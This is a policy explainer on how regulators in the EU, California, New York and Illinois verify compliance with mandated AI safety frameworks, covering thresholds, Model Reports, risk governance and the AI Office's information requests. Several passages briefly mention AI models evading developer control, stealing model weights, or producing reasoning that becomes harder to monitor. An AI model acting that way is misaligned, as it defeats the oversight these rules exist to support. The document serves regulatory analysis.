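# How Regulators Check Compliance with Legally Required AI Safety Frameworks

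## The laws, the companies they bind and the authorities in charge

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it identifies, measures and limits the most serious dangers of its models. It usually names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the tests the company runs to detect them and the safeguards it will add if a model has them. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer. It covers identifying a risk, analysing it and then deciding whether the company can accept it.

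Developers first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that directly or indirectly require them of the largest developers. As of early December 2026, the EU and California rules are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. How an authority learns whether a company follows its framework, and what it can do if the company does not, depends first on whom the law covers and what it lets the authority ask.

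### From voluntary document to legal duty

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models. The article, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires them to report serious incidents and to protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists risk assessment and mitigation, and gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for all these duties. Article 55 does not mention a framework. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 added one. The Code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the Act. In its safety chapter, put online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, signatories promise to create a "state-of-the-art" framework,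 implement it and keep it up to date. The drafters had existing practice to build on. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares passages from the companies' own public documents with the measures in the Code's third draft.

Signing the code of practice helps providers, though perhaps less than commentators suggest. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a signatory complies. Article 55, however, lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance only until a European technical standard exists, and it attaches the presumption to the standard. A provider that doesn't sign can still show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.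 According to the same overview, the Commission could begin to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature explained in the act's findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Newsom called the act a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

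New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley describes this sequence in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the New York text with California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it was the first of the state laws to require yearly independent audits. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial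 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also follows California's closely.

The EU column below depends on a classification that the EU AI Act's *Article 51* sets out.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
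| Who owes a framework | Code signatories whose models carry systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Same test, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same test as California |
| What the developer must write | A framework, and a Model Report on each model, both for the AI Office | A public framework, a public transparency report with each new model, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement at least every two years | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and, from 2028, publication of an auditor's report |
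| Who supervises | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports; the Attorney General sues | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS); the Attorney General sues | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the Attorney General, who sues |
| Text | EU AI Act | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

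The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states. That seems right for definitions and frameworks, and the later Illinois date for the framework will matter little to a company that already publishes one under California law. But the deadlines for reporting incidents differ, and only Illinois requires audits.

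### Which companies the laws cover

The states use a two-part test, and the first part concerns the model. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts to train such a model, so keeping the model in-house does not exempt it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that businesses that only use, host or build applications on someone else's model fall outside the definition.

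A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include a parent company and anything the parent controls, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large.

Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil-penalty clause in each of the three statutes names only large frontier developers, so these lighter duties have little enforcement behind them.

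New York's original bill paired the same count of operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A start-up that spent several hundred million dollars of investors' money on one training run but earned very little would have crossed both of those thresholds. Under the final text, it would not need a framework until its revenue passes the threshold.

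The EU has no revenue test, and its compute threshold is a tenth of the states'. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore carries systemic risk. A company with $200 million in revenue and a model trained on 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's duties but none of the states'. *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that its model should not be classified as carrying systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in the systemic-risk category.

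Outsiders can look up a public company's revenue but cannot easily count the operations in a training run, so supervisors depend on developers to identify themselves. The EU requires developers to notify it. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the agency in each state must publish a list of those that have filed. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). California's SB 53 contains no register, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who meets them.

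### What counts as a catastrophic risk

All three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in the same way, and the definition sets the boundary of what a framework has to cover. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do one of the following:

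- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property loss.

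The single-incident condition excludes harms that are large only in total. If criminals used a model in ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. Slow or diffuse harms, such as damage to users' mental health, are excluded for the same reason. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" is much wider. It covers actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties, so long as the effects can spread at scale. A framework could therefore satisfy a state law but leave gaps under the AI Act.

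### Adequacy and adherence

A supervisor can ask whether a framework is good enough (adequacy) or whether the developer follows it (adherence). The EU's Code separates the two. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories repeat their risk assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is concern about either the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it.

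The AI Office can ask both questions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to a framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable", and its safety chapter adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. This gives the AI Office a standard from outside the company's own document, though a loose one, since the state of the art changes and competent people can disagree about what is acceptable.

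California's Attorney General has a narrower role. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessment and the security of unreleased model weights (the files that hold what a model has learned). It sets no minimum for any of them. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the framework is missing or incomplete, if the company makes false or misleading statements about it, or if the company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The developer itself judges the adequacy of its mitigations, and one of the ten subjects is how it does so before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.

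This arrangement gives companies a reason to draft cautiously. A company that promises a specific test before every release breaks the law when it skips one, but a company that promises to test "where appropriate" is much harder to catch. Judging by the act's findings, the legislators are relying on publicity to address this. They wrote that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

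New York's wording is slightly firmer. Its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, which gives the state a better argument against a vague entry. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) can also write rules that add reporting duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks, and that review could well consider whether they are adequate. But the penalty clause lists the same kinds of failure as California's, which do not include having a weak framework and following it faithfully.

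Illinois focuses on whether developers follow their frameworks and does more to check that they do. From 2028 an independent auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework section of the act, explain any material deviation, and assess its internal controls. Shortly before Pritzker signed the bill, the law firm Akerman described it as a transparency requirement that leaves the public to judge the content of the frameworks.

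### What a supervisor can go on

Evidence on either question can come from six sources: the company's own filings, its answers to formal demands, the supervisor's tests of the model, incident reports, audits, and people inside the company. As of December 2026, no authority has all six under its AI law.

The AI Office has the most direct ways to check compliance. It receives frameworks and Model Reports, and providers must report serious incidents to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information and obtain access to a model. The state statutes rely much more on what developers and their employees send in. Cal OES receives summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and incident reports within 15 days. California also protects employees with risk-related jobs who report a violation to the Attorney General, but SB 53 itself gives Cal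 OES no power to demand further documents or test a model. Under the RAISE Act, DIGIT will receive similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours. Each large developer must also name a contact person for the state's inquiries, but the act has no whistleblower section of its own. Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline, protects whistleblowers and, from 2028, requires the audit. In all three states members of the public can report incidents too.

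Akerman concluded that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. New York's registration portal and the Binghamton centre came after that conclusion and may make it less true of New York. The conclusion still fits the text of California's SB 53, which relies mainly on employees who are willing to contradict a company's account of its own conduct.

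## Frameworks and Model Reports filed with the EU AI Office

Much of what the AI Office learns about a company's safety work comes from documents that the company writes and submits. A company that has signed the Code of Practice and is preparing a new model with systemic risk must send the Office a notification, a framework, a Model Report and, later, updates. The AI Act requires the notification. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the other steps and gives deadlines for most of them.

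### From notification to Model Report

The AI Office can receive the notification before a model crosses the compute threshold, because the two-week deadline also runs from the day the provider learns that it will. According to recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, providers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power before it starts.

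The notification starts the clock for the framework. The company must "confirm" its framework, meaning that everyone who has to approve it under the company's own procedures has done so. The framework is a fairly general document, since the Code requires only a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and limits systemic risk. But it must also include:

- the points in development at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, with reasons for choosing them;
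- the levels of risk, called tiers, that the company uses to decide whether a model is acceptable, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached;
- any process through which outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to go ahead;
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the risk work;
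- how the company will update the framework.

The Model Report is far more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must describe the model's architecture and training and supply the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before any user input. It must justify why the risks are acceptable, list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it decided to proceed. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored each test. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators or explain why it used none, and outline its plans for developing the model over the next six months. Smaller companies may give less detail.

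| Document | When the company must finish it | When the AI Office must have it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | | Within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of the provider learning that it will |
| Framework | Within four weeks of the notification, and at least two weeks before release | Five business days after the company confirms it |
| Framework update | Without undue delay after an assessment shows the need | Five business days after the company confirms it |
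| Model Report | Before release | By the release date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Model Report update | Within a reasonable time; before release if the company deliberately changes the model | Five business days after the company confirms it, and at least every six months for its most capable models |

If a company notified the Commission on Monday 3 May 2027 and released the model on 1 September, it would have to confirm its framework by 31 May and give the AI Office access by 7 June. The Model Report would be due on 1 September. If the Office considered the company to be acting in good faith, the company could send an interim report that day, with its justification for release and any major changes in the risk landscape, and the full report by 22 September. Before release, the Office might therefore have about three months to study the framework but no time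 to study the Model Report. The Code contains no step at which the Office approves either document.

A Model Report can come even later for a model that a company first uses in-house. The company's framework must take account of models it is developing or using, but the report is due only when a model goes on the market, which could be months after in-house use begins. The report must then describe that use, including any part the model played in developing or testing other models. California and New York cover this period better, through regular summaries of risks from internal use.

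After release, the company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A serious incident, access to new tools or a better test method could all do so. The six-month rule for the most capable models has exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or when the company will release a stronger model within a month. The "reasonable time" for other updates is hard to enforce because the five-day deadline starts only once the company has approved its own update.

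Companies file all these documents through EU SEND, a secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* prescribes. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions, and a company may redact its Model Report only where national security law requires it. A company must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published, such as the exact settings of a filter. The published summary of a Model Report must still describe the assessment results and the safeguards in general terms.

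### What the AI Office can check on paper

The AI Office could detect some failures from the documents alone. It can see that a report came late or that an update lacks the required changelog. A careful reader could also notice if a Model Report doesn't mention a test that the provider promised in its framework to run at a certain stage of training.

The Code also requires the company to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. This applies to four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. For any other risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are not suitable.

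The wording of each tier affects how easily reviewers can tell whether a model has reached it. If a framework's biological tier begins when a model "significantly helps" untrained people to make a pathogen, two reviewers could read the same test results and disagree about whether the model had done so. If the tier instead begins when biology graduates using the model pass a specified laboratory-planning test at twice the rate of graduates with only a web browser, a Model Report giving rates of 45% and 20% would show that the model had reached it. Because tiers must be "measurable", the AI Office can object to the first wording before the company has tested anything.

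Under the Code's stopping rule, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, under criteria it wrote itself. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards, and assess the risks again. If a model reached a higher tier than its predecessors, the company could add safeguards and conclude that they made the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail, but the margin only has to be "appropriate". To show that a company broke the stopping rule, a supervisor would therefore usually have to challenge the company's reasoning, unless the company had committed in its framework not to release a model above a given tier.

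The list of conditions that would undo the company's justification may be more useful. If a company writes that its case for release would fail once someone found a reliable way around its filter for biological questions, and a researcher publishes such a method, the AI Office can cite that statement and expect an updated report. Companies have a reason to keep these lists short, and the Code sets no minimum number of entries.

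Test results are harder to check. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples can reveal that the model misunderstood or refused the task, in which case a low score would not show that it lacked the ability. But if a faulty tool spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would miss the fault 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), while fifty would miss it about 0.5% of the time. The company must supply a "sufficiently large" number of samples only if the Office asks. Even a large sample cannot show what a more determined tester would have got the model to do, so the Office would need to run its own tests to find out.

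The AI Office may never see the most direct evidence of adherence unless it asks. In a yearly assessment of its own framework, each signatory must record any instance in which it did not follow the framework, the reasons, and a plan to fix whatever might cause a recurrence. Signatories must file the framework and its updates with the Office, but not the assessment. Companies must keep track of their key decisions on risk so that they can show their adherence on request, and must keep a model's technical documentation for at least 10 years after its release. The Office can obtain these records through its formal power to request information.

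### Commitment 8: who in the company answers for risk

An organisation chart is easier to check than a biology test, so Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk, is a fairly good example of what a review on paper can establish. The framework must describe who holds each of the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1: overseeing the company's risk management, owning the risks and managing them day to day, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate.

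The Code offers companies a model arrangement. A company that follows it, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it satisfies Measure 8.1:

- a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, does the overseeing;
- the executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates;
- another executive, such as a chief risk officer, does the monitoring and may not also run research or product development;
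- a head of internal audit or someone similar, with an audit team, provides the assurance.

If a framework gave the monitoring job to the vice-president in charge of model training, the AI Office could see the conflict from the document alone, but the consequences would be less clear. The company would lose the presumption that it complies with Measure 8.1, but it would not automatically have broken the measure, because companies may allocate the responsibilities to suit their own structure. The AI Office would have to argue that this arrangement was unsuitable.

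The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where "the need for clarification is greatest". It interprets the measure using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the measure's purpose, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The study presumably does not bind the Commission or the courts, but a company whose framework departs from the checklist without explanation can now expect a question about it.

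*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside set of criteria for grading company frameworks, also looks for a risk executive who is responsible for the process but does not own the risks. It goes further than the Code in saying that a framework should specify what risk information the board receives, in what format and how often. Measure 8.1 does not require this, so a company could name a person for every role without specifying what the board is told.

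The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that OpenAI's framework assigns oversight of systemic risk under the AI Act to OpenAI Ireland Limited and the duties under California's law to OpenAI OpCo LLC. That identifies the legal entity the AI Office should write to. In the Code's example, however, a board committee or an independent body does the overseeing, so the Office would also want to know who in Ireland has that role and whether they can overrule the people who build the models in the United States.

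Regulators can learn little from documents about compliance with two parts of Commitment 8. Measure 8.2 requires the board to oversee the allocation of enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. An organisation chart can show that a company has a chief risk officer without showing whether that officer has two staff or fifty. Measure 8.3 calls for a "healthy risk culture", and the Code suggests signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which employees report that they are comfortable raising concerns. Employees are a better source on this than the company's filings.

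### What signing changes

Signing the Code does not add to a company's legal duties. The European Commission explains in a question-and-answer page that the Code is guidance on obligations that already exist under the Act. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, likewise concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". It seems to follow that a broken commitment is evidence, perhaps strong evidence, that a company has breached Article 55, but that the Commission still has to show the breach itself.

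Signing the GPAI Code of Practice does change how the European Commission checks a company. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. Someone with authority to bind the company has to sign. But according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a signatory may withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter only.

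The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed all three. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it is in the same position as OpenAI on safety but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign any of the Code, according to *AI Act*, an account of the Code by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories plus xAI, fewer than the 26 or so early signatories reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Most of the smaller signatories are unlikely to have a model that carries systemic risk, so the safety chapter, including its framework requirements, has little practical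 effect on them.

Meta refused to sign the Code, but Article 55 still applies to it if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. A non-signatory must tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code one by one. It also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information and for access to their models, since the Office will understand less about how they comply.

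The four-week and five-day deadlines exist only in the Code, so a company that refuses to sign cannot miss them, and the AI Office loses its easiest checks. But the company has to build its own argument for compliance and defend it against a comparison with the Code. A company that has a strong safety team and dislikes the Code's wording might accept this, but refusal looks like a poor choice for one that hopes to avoid attention.

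The arrangement is also temporary, because European technical standards will eventually replace the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* projects that they will arrive in August 2027 or later.

### Models released before August 2025

The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Until the deadline, the AI Office cannot treat a missing Model Report on o3 as a breach. Newer models do not get this extra time, so OpenAI needed a Model Report for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at launch or shortly after.

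The AI Office also promised signatories a grace period until 2 August 2026, which covered new models too. During that period, the Office would not treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they had not yet implemented all of them, and would instead help them comply fully. Late or incomplete filings by signatories now count as breaches of those commitments, at least for models that reached the market after August 2025.

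Under an appendix to the Code, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a "safe reference model", even though it never went through the full assessment. If a company can show that a new model is similarly safe or safer, it may skip the public summary and the six-monthly updates for the new model. The company must know the older model well enough to compare the two, and the claim will be hard to make for a model much more capable than anything from 2025. For a smaller or cheaper model, though, the AI Office may have to check a comparison with an older model on which it holds no report.

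### The objection that companies write their own yardstick

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Martino Lena argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Companies decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Some of these decisions are value judgements, but companies present them in their documents as technical methods, and nothing compels them to label these decisions as choices.

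Her examples come from public documents and events. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and counted refusals as successes in some capability tests, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released it anyway, and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, then committed days later to hosting outside evaluators. She accepts that all these decisions may be defensible, but objects that regulators and the public have no common basis for challenging them.

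Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a company must explain in its Model Report how it scored its tests, which would cover how it treated refusals. It must also describe the access it gave outside evaluators, or justify giving none. The Code's examples of changes to report include a model's chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before an answer) becoming harder for humans to read. The AI Office should therefore see most of these choices, even if the public does not.

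That addresses the point about visibility but not the one about standards. A company can disclose that it relies on alignment as its main safeguard, and the Code doesn't specify when this becomes unacceptable. The Code also defines "best practice" as what providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice beyond that. If every leading company used a weak method for estimating the risk of manipulation, the AI Office would have to look to academic research for something better.

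Drafters and regulators reply that nobody yet knows enough to write fixed standards. Samwald and colleagues called the search for the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", and the Code credits companies that find better ones. It also provides that AI Office guidance will shape its interpretation, and the Office will review the text at least every two years. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Martino Lena agrees that fixed standards are unrealistic for now. She proposes that the next version include a public list, kept by the regulator, of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Companies would record their decision and reasons at each point, so that the Office could compare them.

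Her proposal is modest and seems worth adopting. It would let the AI Office notice that one developer counts refusals as successes while another counts them as failures, and ask why, though it would not make any company's tier stricter.

### What is publicly known of the filings

Outsiders know much more about who signed the Code than about what the signatories have filed. The Commission's instructions for EU SEND list the documents companies should submit but do not mention a public register of them.

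OpenAI has disclosed more than the Code requires. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for both the EU Code and California's law. The framework covers the Code's four specified risks, along with model reporting, security, incident response and outside expert input. OpenAI still manages the most serious risks under its older Preparedness Framework, including through internal practices that go beyond the law. To hold the company to one of those practices, an official would have to check whether the filed framework includes it.

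*Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, cites the company's frameworks, its system cards (the public reports it issues with major models) and its work with outside testers. It does not mention OpenAI submitting a Model Report for any model. A system card may overlap heavily with a Model Report, but the Code also requires material that companies rarely publish, such as random samples from every relevant test and plans for the next six months.

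The number of reports should be small for now. In a statement the Future of Life Institute published with the Code, the chairs of the drafting groups said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and the European Commission has put the threshold under review. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published count of the Model Reports the AI Office holds or list of the models they cover.

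## Binding information requests from the EU AI Office

The AI Office can also request information that companies leave out of their filings. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the Office, demand documents and answers from any provider of a general-purpose AI model, including one that refused to sign the Code of Practice. The Commission first used this power in August 2026, three weeks after it took effect.

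### What Article 91 allows

Before requesting information, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues", which the Office has held since August 2025, as "a first tool of choice". It says the Office may use its formal powers if these talks are not sufficient. A company that cooperates in the talks may avoid a formal request. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the August request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them.

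A request can cover the documentation that providers must draw up under Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose models, and under Article 55. It can also cover "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For a safety framework, that could include the raw logs of a test, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, or a signatory's yearly assessment of its own framework. The main limit is that the information must be necessary, so the Commission has to be able to explain how it bears on a duty in the Act.

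Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

The Act doesn't say how long companies should have to reply to a request. The procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), require the European Commission to weigh the interests of those concerned against the need to move quickly when it sets a deadline. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. Companies reply electronically with a certified signature. If a file won't open, the Commission treats it as not received, but must tell the company and give it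 a chance to fix the problem.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine, as it would for breaching the safety duties themselves. Before imposing the fine, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request if the first went unanswered, and the company would risk a fine only after that. Article 101 does not require a second request, so a company cannot count on getting one.

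The Commission can normally fine a company for a false answer up to five years after the company gave it. A new request in the same investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years in all. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission asked about two subjects. Its safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, Virkkunen told Euractiv. They covered:

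- how the company protects its models and the physical infrastructure behind them, including against theft by a person or by an AI;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

These subjects match the Code's requirements fairly closely. The Office can therefore compare the answers with any Model Reports the companies have filed.

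The other set concerned copyright and training data. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, and many had published very little. Euractiv reported that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the summary or had not responded to informal copyright inquiries. According to a law-firm briefing on Mondaq, the companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply detailed summaries. These requests have little to do with safety frameworks, but they show the Office turning to formal demands after informal contact failed.

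It is less clear how many companies received safety questions. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia but doesn't split them by subject. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among them and that all the replies concerned safety and security, which probably merges the two sets. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Going by the estimate of the Code's drafters, there are probably far fewer than 30 such providers.

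Sources also disagree about the date. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August, while the Mondaq briefing gives 29 August. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv and Borak both reported them on 26 August. Euractiv said the Commission had acted "this week", which began on Monday the 24th. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen posted about the Commission's enforcement on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29–30 August, and the Mondaq briefing may have taken its date from her post.

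### Whether the companies had to answer

The Mondaq briefing calls the requests formal and legally binding. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which in EU law can mean a request the recipient is free to ignore. The two descriptions are compatible because the AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems.

A model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is the trained software underlying a system, which is a product such as ChatGPT. The AI Office supervises some systems as well as models, including most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets the Office ask for information by simple request or by decision. A simple request must tell the company that it doesn't have to reply, but that any reply must be correct. A decision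 is binding, though the company can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* provides for fines on companies that don't comply with a decision.

| | Request about a model (Article 91) | Simple request about a system (Article 75a) | Decision about a system (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company reply? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can the Commission fine it for silence? | Yes | No | Yes |
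| Which answers can lead to a fine? | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |

Article 91 makes no such distinction. It requires the provider to "supply the information requested", and Article 101 provides for a fine if it does not. This rule applies to the August requests because they concerned duties on model providers, so a reply was not optional even though the title included the word "simple". Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* had earlier quoted Virkkunen as saying that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August 2026.

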